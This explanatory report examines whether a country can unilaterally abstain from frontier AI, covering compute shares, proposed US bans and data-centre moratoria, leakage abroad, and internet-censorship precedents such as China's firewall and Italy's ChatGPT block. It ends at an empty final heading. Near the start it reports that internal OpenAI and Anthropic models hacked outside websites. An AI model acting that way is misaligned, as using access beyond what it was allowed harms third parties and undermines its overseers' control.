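# Unilateral abstention from frontier AI: whether a state can hold back alone, and what follows for international governance

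## What would it mean for a country to opt out of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A small number of companies do that work, nearly all in the United States and China. Most countries build no frontier AI because they lack the means, but a few have the means. A state abstains if it could develop frontier AI but chooses not to, and stops those under its jurisdiction from developing it. An abstention is a pause if the government means it to be temporary, and unilateral if no other state has made a matching commitment.

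The question became pressing in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside websites. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to back an international effort to control the pace of AI development, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The signatories partly agreed with Bessent. They too believed that one country cannot slow the field alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

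### What building a frontier model takes

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through it while software adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them outstrips supply, according to *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents,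 after growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The chips need electricity, and developers want it quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that speed mattered more than the price of power. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They put the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters in 2026 at some $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP. That sum overstates the cost of frontier development, because much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI has pointed out. Cloud customers and ordinary users take up a good deal of it.

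Researchers are the remaining input, and they cluster too. According to figures in EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), about a fifth as many top-tier AI researchers work in the European Union as in the United States.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access over the internet, as the leading American laboratories do, or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Chinese companies have made open-weight releases a central part of their strategy. Moonshot AI, for example, released its Kimi K3 model this way in July 2026.

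Through distillation, a company can learn from a rival's stronger model without access to its weights. It sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the replies. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's evidence that three Chinese developers did this, collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

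A country that trains no models of its own can still obtain models close to the best, because open-weight models have repeatedly closed most of the gap to the frontier within months. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) calls this the rubber-band dynamic and adds that it may not last, since the leading firms are trying harder to protect their models from imitation.

### Degrees of abstention

A country can opt out of frontier AI to different degrees. In rising order of strictness, its government can refuse to fund frontier development, ban training above some level of compute or capability, ban the data centres that host the compute, or ban the use of the models. A government can take any of these steps without taking the next one.

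One way for a state to opt out is to withdraw public funding, but the effect depends on who funds frontier work in that country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the US government cancelled all its AI grants, these companies' training runs would remain lawful and mostly funded. In a country where the state is the main investor, the same decision might end frontier work altogether.

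A ban on training goes further and need not affect data centres. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the bill would still let British data centres run today's models and British developers train anything below that level. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government does not support the bill. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stricter bill for the United States that would ban superintelligence and also halt advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Such a halt would stop work already under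 way, while a ban on superintelligence alone binds developers only when they come near a threshold that no public model has crossed.

A country could also refuse to host the compute while its people go on using AI over the internet. Europe is close to this position, though no European law forbids AI data centres. The EU has only 5% as many AI chips per head as the United States, but its people use generative AI at 109% of the American rate, according to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute. The usage figure rests on a Microsoft estimate, but even with a generous margin of error, the gap between use and hosting would be very wide. A hosting ban is also open to leakage, in which some of the banned activity moves to other countries.

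A ban on use is the strictest measure because it affects every office and phone, but a state can adopt it before other measures. In 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and kept them off the market for weeks, as the Center for American Progress recounts. It imposed no general ban on training. A state can thus restrict what people use while its companies keep building models, which is the reverse of what most advocates of abstention have in mind.

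### Abstention and incapacity

A promise not to build a frontier model costs little if the state could not have built one. Späth's analysis puts nearly every government in that position. The chain of inputs behind advanced AI has near-monopolies at each layer, and Späth concludes that no state outside the United States and China can secure independent access to all of them, however much it spends. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the same judgement about matching American or Chinese capabilities: no middle power can do it individually. (A middle power is an advanced economy with some leverage over AI but no leading frontier developer.)

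Incapacity is a matter of degree, however. The EU is rich enough that people discuss what catching up would cost, and The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026) mentions roughly €800 billion over three years. Its columnist, Soumaya Keynes, compares the idea to a jogger's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. If the EU renounced frontier training, it would give up an option, but an expensive one that it shows few signs of using.

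A state that gives up little by not training frontier models may have much more to lose by refusing other roles in the AI supply chain. The United Arab Emirates is not a leading developer, yet Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank it alongside the United States at the top of their table of places to put a data centre, largely because big projects there move fast. An Emirati pledge not to train frontier models would mean little to the companies at the frontier, but if the country pledged not to host their chips, it would give up a large industry. The effect of any pledge therefore depends on what the state would have done without it.

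### Which states could abstain, and from what

Few countries have a frontier programme to give up, judging by compute, the easiest input to count. The shares below come from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute, which retrieved the data in late November 2026.

| Country or group | Share of world AI chip compute | Place in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Leader |
| China | 9.9% | Close follower |
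| European Union (27 states) | 5.1% | Middle powers; the Netherlands also controls a choke point |
| Japan | 1.6% | Middle power with a choke point |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | Middle power |
| South Korea | 0.4% | Middle power with a choke point |
| Singapore | 0.2% | Small host |
| All others | 9.6% | Mostly users; includes Taiwan, which controls a choke point |

The United States leads the world in AI compute by a wide margin, and its share is still rising. According to the Chinese-language report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), it took 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide from 2022 onward, and 78% in the first half of 2026. The lead of the best American models over those of other countries, which analysts measure in months, is much smaller than the hardware gap would suggest.

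China is the close follower. 何 also reported that it has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it depends on weaker chips and faces export controls. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, China and the United States together account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's database in August 2026. On these numbers, only those two governments can abstain in the full sense of stopping frontier development that is already happening.

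The middle powers are far behind. The Straits Times noted that only one of the 64 top large language models is European. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. They add that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. Britain is an awkward case because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, is based in London but has an American owner and relies mostly on American hardware. A British training ban would therefore affect some frontier researchers, but they might continue their work elsewhere.

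Some states that build little frontier AI control a supply that others cannot easily replace. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Arbel and Tokson give lithography as their main exception to the rule that AI know-how spreads fast. They say leads in lithography have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a published paper. Stanford HAI reported that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. This memory is one of three critical components whose supply Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks. Japanese firms sell chipmaking equipment and materials.

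Unlike the others, these states can abstain by declining to supply, but it is less certain how far their governments control the supply. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which elements each country's companies provide and which are produced on its territory. Swiss companies provide nine elements, while Switzerland hosts production of one; Vietnamese companies provide one, while Vietnam hosts production of four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection establishes government control. A government may have authority over the company but not the factory, or the reverse.

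People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), but most of the world's countries supply little of it. Those countries have no frontier development to stop, though their governments can restrict the use of AI and some can refuse data centres.

### Leaving development and leaving the rules

People also say that a country has "opted out" when it refuses the rules for AI and goes on building. The United States did so at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when it and Britain declined to sign a declaration on making AI safe. Some 60 other countries signed, including France, India, Japan and China, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. A state that stays outside an agreement others have joined, or later leaves it, is a holdout. The US federal government has also opposed attempts by US states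 to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Commentators who favour this course point to the American lead in AI. One essay in Lawfare warned that limiting the country's ability to innovate in AI would have serious consequences for its long-term interests, and that policymakers should keep this in mind when other governments ask for a say.

A country's decision to develop frontier AI is independent of its decision to join international agreements on it. China signed the Paris declaration and continues to build. Britain did not sign, but more than 70 of its MPs and peers now want their government to ban superintelligence at home and press for a global treaty, which would end one kind of AI development in Britain and place the country under much stricter rules.

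Opting out of developing frontier AI affects other countries differently from opting out of international rules on it. If a state opts out of development, there is one fewer developer, and the state can still negotiate over what the others may do. A state that opts out of the rules keeps building, and inspectors have no right to enter its data centres, which weakens verification (how states check that others keep to an agreement).

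## Can a government stop frontier development inside its own borders?

To abstain, a government has to stop its own agencies and the companies on its territory from training frontier models. It can regulate training runs, chip imports, developers, or the data centres that house the chips. Members of the US Congress have drafted bills that use several of these approaches, and how much each bill would stop depends heavily on its definitions.

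### Licensing large training runs

Under a licensing scheme, a developer needs permission to train any model that takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. The developer can estimate beforehand how many operations a training run will take from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

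Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a superintelligence bill in September 2026 that uses 10^25 operations as its threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would immediately pause work on systems at or above that level. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

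Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A 2025 Senate bill would instead fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying with federal review of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The biggest American technology companies together spend about $1.8 billion a day on compute clusters, so they could treat the minimum fine as a business expense.

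A limit on total operations applies to the whole training run, wherever the chips are. A rule based on location is easier to escape, because developers can spread training over several sites that each process a share of the data and regularly exchange weight updates. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress defined a covered data centre as a set of "physically co-located machines" with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. If a developer had linked two sites with 60,000 H100s each, neither site would have been covered.

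Licensing also has gaps. Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability, and distillation can reduce the number further. Sanders and Casar's bill partly covers this gap by also banning systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. But officials can test for such abilities only once a model exists. An American company might also train its model in a rented data centre abroad. A law that binds companies and citizens wherever they work would cover that run, but investigators would need the host country's help to prove it took place.

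### Chip imports and orders to companies

Almost every country imports its leading AI chips, so a government could require a licence for each large shipment and make buyers register where they install the chips. These controls would be less effective in China than in Britain, because Chinese companies make some of their own chips. Import controls don't affect chips already in the country, or a company that rents chips abroad and sends only data across the border. Smugglers can carry a few chips in a suitcase, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them.

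Because so few companies do frontier work, a government could also order them by name to stop. The US government came close to this in 2026 when it kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. Such an order can take effect within days and extend to a company's foreign subsidiaries. It does not bind companies it does not name, including any that former employees set up. The US Constitution also forbids Congress to punish named parties by statute, so the companies could challenge a law that singled them out. Sanders also demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause and threatened action in the Senate if they refused, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, but such a demand has no legal force.

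### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-centre bill

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and its cooling equipment is visible from the air. Senator Bernie Sanders targeted these sites in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

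The bill would forbid anyone to start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre in the United States. A facility qualifies if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. Connected sites count as one data centre if the same company owns, operates or controls them, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt limit by splitting a campus into small buildings, but it might by renting space from several unrelated owners. The "at scale" test has no minimum size and could cover those sites too, but the bill does not define the phrase.

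Owners of existing data centres could go on running them and training frontier models in them, so the bill limits only growth. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. After one year, a developer held to its present chips would have about 30% of the compute it would have had by growing at that rate. The bill also leaves "upgrading" undefined. If owners could replace old chips with new ones inside the same building, they could avoid much of the limit.

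The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before release.
- AI's economic gains must benefit workers, with policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
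- Affected communities must have the power to reject a data centre, and those that go ahead must create union jobs.

Safety is only one item on this list, so even if AI companies proved their models safe, the moratorium would continue until Congress had also settled questions of labour, energy and redistribution. The sponsors are open about these aims. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the purpose as slowing AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

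The bill also addresses the objection that American companies would build elsewhere. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres in any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The ban would also cover reexports, or shipments from one foreign country to another. The United States has not passed these laws itself, and few countries, if any, seem to have them all, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world, including allies. The export ban has no end date either, and it would outlast the moratorium at home.

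Enforcement is weaker than in Sanders and Casar's bill. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the text sets no fine or prison term for a company that keeps building.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two weeks after the election, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). By July, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had already threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily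 on Energy*, 2026). Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill and either persuade President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, to sign it or win a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

### Moratoria in New York and Singapore

Local governments in the United States acted first, and by March 2026 more than 100 communities had enacted data-centre moratoria, according to Sanders' office. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In July New York became the first state to impose one, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new projects that need more than 50 megawatts. At the time, data centres and other large electricity users with a combined demand of more than 12 gigawatts were seeking grid connections in the state,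 according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

New York's pause on data centers lasts up to a year and is meant to protect the environment and the grid (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). It is too recent to have measurable results. It may affect politics more than compute, since developers can still build in other states. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, found that AI advocates feared the pause would embolden Democrats in those states.

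Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they were using about 7% of the country's electricity. It lifted the moratorium in 2022 and the next year awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity under strict efficiency rules. During the pause, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, which had few data centres before and now has one of the largest clusters in South-East Asia. The moratorium achieved its aim of saving land and power at home, but it would have achieved little if the aim had been to limit the world's compute.

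### How much of the work would move abroad

What happened in Johor is leakage, which economists measure by dividing the extra activity a ban causes abroad by the activity it stops at home. If a ban stops 100 training runs a year at home and causes 30 extra runs abroad, the leakage rate is 30% and the world total falls by 70. At 100%, the ban would change only where the work happens, and above 100% it would increase the total.

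Climate economists have studied leakage closely because a carbon price in one country can push steel and cement production into another. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 studies and found that leakage estimates typically ran from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. Those figures came from economic models and depend on the modellers' assumptions. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) obtained a rate as high as 130% in a model where energy-intensive industry could relocate easily. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined actual trade and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had caused leakage. But carbon prices were low in the years it covered, and many factories received free permits.

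Research may move abroad more easily than steelmaking, and stem cell research provides a test case. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Research funded privately or by individual states remained legal. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in the field, left California for Cambridge in England that year. *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research Related to Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Levine 2008) compared countries' output in this field with their output in related areas of biology. The United States published less than its output in those areas would predict, while Britain, Israel and Singapore published more.

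Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American output fell 35% to 40% below its expected level after the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, led by researchers at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners. Much of the adjustment came through new funding and collaborations, which did not require scientists to emigrate. Neither paper gives a leakage rate, because neither measured how much of the foreign research would have happened anyway. A ban on frontier training would also be much harder to work around than this limit on funding, which applied to a field where one laboratory could do important work on a modest budget.

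Leakage in AI is likely to be low, at least at first. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the US can regulate them wherever their chips are. A company that moved abroad would need time to arrange power, buildings and chips there. Few places could host it quickly, since even Europe has little AI computing power.

But a frontier developer needs only a small fraction of the world's chips. About 28% of world compute, equivalent to roughly 4.8 million H100s, is outside the United States. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about a month. The chips abroad are already in use, but a rich enough developer could outbid the current users. The model is a file that someone can copy across a border in hours, and researchers can work for a foreign company from home unless the law forbids that too.

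Leakage also depends on what happens to the chips that the abstaining country no longer buys. The United States acquires most of the world's new AI compute, so if American companies stopped buying, Nvidia could sell far more chips to foreign customers who now have to wait. Without an export ban, leakage could therefore rise far above the usual estimates for climate policy within a few years, limited mainly by how fast other countries could build data centres. With the export ban in Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill, leakage would consist mostly of people, methods and model weights, plus any chips other countries could make themselves.

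### How long a ban would last

A legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one passed, and a president can cancel a predecessor's order by signing a new one. Bush's limit on stem-cell funding lasted until March 2009, when Barack Obama revoked it less than two months after taking office. The data-centre bill sets a long list of conditions for ending its moratorium, but a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

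The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill has a different problem, because how long it lasts depends on the executive branch. A president who favoured AI could end the pause by staffing the new department quickly and having it write permissive rules, while one who opposed AI could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts empty.

Companies that expected a ban to last only until the next election would have reason to keep their chips and staff and prepare for their next training run. A treaty or a constitutional amendment would be harder to undo than an ordinary law, but either would also need much broader support.

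A government can also ban frontier development publicly while running a secret programme of its own. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then built up a large hidden programme to make them. The data-centre bill contains no exemption for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, so in law it would cover them. But the Department of Energy would enforce it, and that department designs nuclear weapons and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers at its laboratories. Other governments can detect a large computing site by satellite, but not whether it is simulating warheads or training a frontier model.

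## Can a country keep out AI that others have built? The evidence from state control of the internet

If a government stops frontier development in its country, people there can still use foreign AI. To prevent that, it would also have to ban use, which is the strictest form of abstention. No country has banned all AI, so the closest precedent is state control of the internet, which most people depend on to reach models in data centres elsewhere. Some governments have tried for more than 20 years to keep foreign websites out, with very different methods and results.

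### China's border filters and domestic substitutes

To open a website, a computer first asks a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's IP address. It then connects to that address and sends the site's name, usually unencrypted. The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign traffic, can interfere at each step. Its inspection devices sit at or near the country's border gateways, according to *Mind the IP Gap* (2025). Researchers documented false DNS answers from the firewall as early as 2002. A user who receives a false answer connects to the wrong address and doesn't reach the site.

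*Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the firewall also blocks listed IP addresses, reads site names as encrypted connections begin, and inspects unencrypted pages. It looks for traffic typical of circumvention tools, including virtual private networks (VPNs), which send encrypted traffic through a server abroad.

In a draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2018) found that China's firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited sites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook. They cited an estimate that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought tools to get past it. Price can't be the main obstacle, because when Habib and colleagues surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the firewall, those who relied only on commercial proxy services paid a median of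 $2.80 a month. Respondents mentioned access to ChatGPT as one of the attractions. The researchers recruited through anti-censorship channels, so their survey cannot show how common the practice is among ordinary users.

Most people have little need for such tools because Chinese companies supply close substitutes for what the firewall blocks. In 2017, the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic, compared with three of the top ten in South Korea. The same now applies to AI. ChatGPT is unavailable, but Chinese companies can offer chatbots to the public after registering them with the authorities, and some of these run on models close to the frontier.

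### Russia's move to approved lists

Russia's internet grew up with many private operators and foreign connections, which made central filtering harder. In 2018 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram by its IP addresses. Telegram switched to addresses rented from Amazon and Google, and the regulator blocked millions of those too. The blocks disrupted many unrelated services, but Telegram mostly kept working, and the regulator gave up in 2020.

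Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 requires operators to install filtering equipment that the regulator controls remotely. Officials can use this equipment to slow a service without blocking it, as they did to Twitter in 2021. The law also provides for a national version of the domain name system (DNS), so that Russian sites could in principle keep working if the country cut its foreign links.

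Since about 2024 Russia has been moving from blocking listed sites to allowing only listed ones, according to dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026). The approved list takes effect when the authorities cut mobile internet, and by November 2026 it covered more than 900 services, including the search company Yandex, the online shop Ozon and the government's portal. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the list had almost reached the technical limit of what operators can handle, as reported in Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

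An approved list blocks a new foreign AI service by default, before any official has heard of it, but it also blocks nearly everything else. Some unwanted material still gets through. Officials found banned content and advertisements for VPNs on approved sites, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that unrelated sites often share an IP address, so an operator that allows one may also allow the others. In August 2026 the ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites to separate blocks of addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026).

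### Iran's shutdowns and North Korea's closed network

Iran has built a National Information Network, which keeps banking, government services and local apps on servers inside the country. This lets the state cut the links abroad without stopping everything at home. It did so for 88 days in 2026, from 28 February to 26 May, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). When access returned, users found it slower than before. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that Instagram and TikTok remained extremely difficult to reach even with a VPN.

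Iran's communications minister acknowledged that the wartime restrictions had caused direct losses and lower revenue in the technology sector and the digital economy (MTV Lebanon, *وزير الاتصالات الإيرانية*). The losses from the shutdown alone would be hard to estimate reliably, because the war was damaging the same businesses at the same time.

Satellite internet threatens this system because the signal does not pass through Iranian cables. According to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), a deputy minister said in September that if Starlink, the American satellite service, spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead.

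North Korea has gone furthest in controlling the internet. Most people who have a computer can reach only Kwangmyong, a domestic network not connected to the global internet, while a few officials and researchers have full access. The state also controls devices, and its phones and computers are designed to reject files that lack a government signature. Foreign films still enter the country on memory sticks, even though a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing them.

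The North Korean government makes exceptions for its own purposes. In 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies. A state can therefore bar nearly its whole population from using foreign AI and still use it itself.

### What Beijing students did with free access

People can get around every one of these barriers, so their effect depends on how many people want to. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in a field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, 331 of whom were already paying for a circumvention tool. They randomly divided the other 1,476 into groups and gave 963 of them a free 18-month subscription to a premium tool. The tool normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and then ran by default.

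Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some students, both with and without the tool, to read foreign news. For the first two months, they sent newsletters about blocked websites. For the next two, they ran quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times, and paid $2.50 for a correct answer in each round. Including students without the tool let them check whether the newsletters alone changed opinions.

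Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it for foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research summary from Stanford University. Fear does not seem to explain this, since most of those who used the tool visited blocked pornography at least once, even though they knew that the researchers logged their foreign browsing.

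With encouragement, average reading time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading foreign news after the payments ended. About 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the free subscription expired. Compared with students who had no access, the newly exposed students reported 21% less trust in the Chinese government and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. But the information did not spread far. Roommates of students who followed foreign news and knew about a censored event were only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

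Chen and Yang used these results to simulate the effect of giving many more students access. Free tools alone would leave censorship largely intact, but if every student also received the encouragement, enough of them would seek out foreign news to inform the whole student population. A barrier that people can get around can therefore still shape most people's behaviour, as long as few of them know or care about what it blocks.

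Many people would know and care if a state blocked AI. Chen and Yang describe research by Hobbs and Roberts, who found that China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014 led many users to get circumvention tools and then visit other blocked sites for the first time. People who use a chatbot every day probably resemble those Instagram users more than the students who had never read The New York Times. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. Scientists in those countries may have had more to gain from it, since many of them write papers in a foreign language.

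### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy provided a more direct test in spring 2023, when its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data because of privacy concerns. OpenAI itself withdrew ChatGPT from the country, so Italian internet providers did not need to filter anything (Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek*). The Garante offered to lift the order if, by 30 April, OpenAI met conditions on transparency, users' rights and the legal basis for training on personal data (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). The service returned on 28 April, according to Fortune (2023).

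*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block began and the four after. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work. However, the chance that a developer closed an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by about a third from a low base.

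Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days after the block began. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with faulty code, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. Their paper replaces an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which was based on about 8,000 users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% for two days and then recovered. The 50% figure referred to software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and it should no longer serve as an estimate of the block's effect.

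Italians also looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index of search interest, and averaged about 21 points above the expected level over the week. About 9% more people used unlisted entry points to Tor, an anonymity network. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, so they could not tell how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

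A few days may be too short to detect the effect on software projects that take weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. It found that the loss of ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by code contributions and new projects, by 6.4%, and that developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%.

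The longer study is the better guide to the effects of a lasting block, though it too covers the loss of only one chatbot. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. AI in 2023 could also do far less programming than it can now, so the loss to developers from a ban on all AI in 2026 would probably be much larger than 6.4%.

The 2023 block changed the product more than it changed Italians' access to AI. Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their data used for training and added age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the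 Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

The regulator had more trouble with a company that would not cooperate. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek the same day to stop processing Italians' data (Garante, 2025). The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who already had it could still use it, and the website stayed open, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*.

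Longo explains that Italian law gave the Garante no power to make internet providers block the site, although providers must already block pirated football streams and illegal betting. Parliament could grant that power with a new law. The Cross-Border Data Forum wrote in 2026 that the order still stood and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market, but the claim of exclusion is overstated if anyone with a browser can still reach the service.

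### Hosted models and downloaded models

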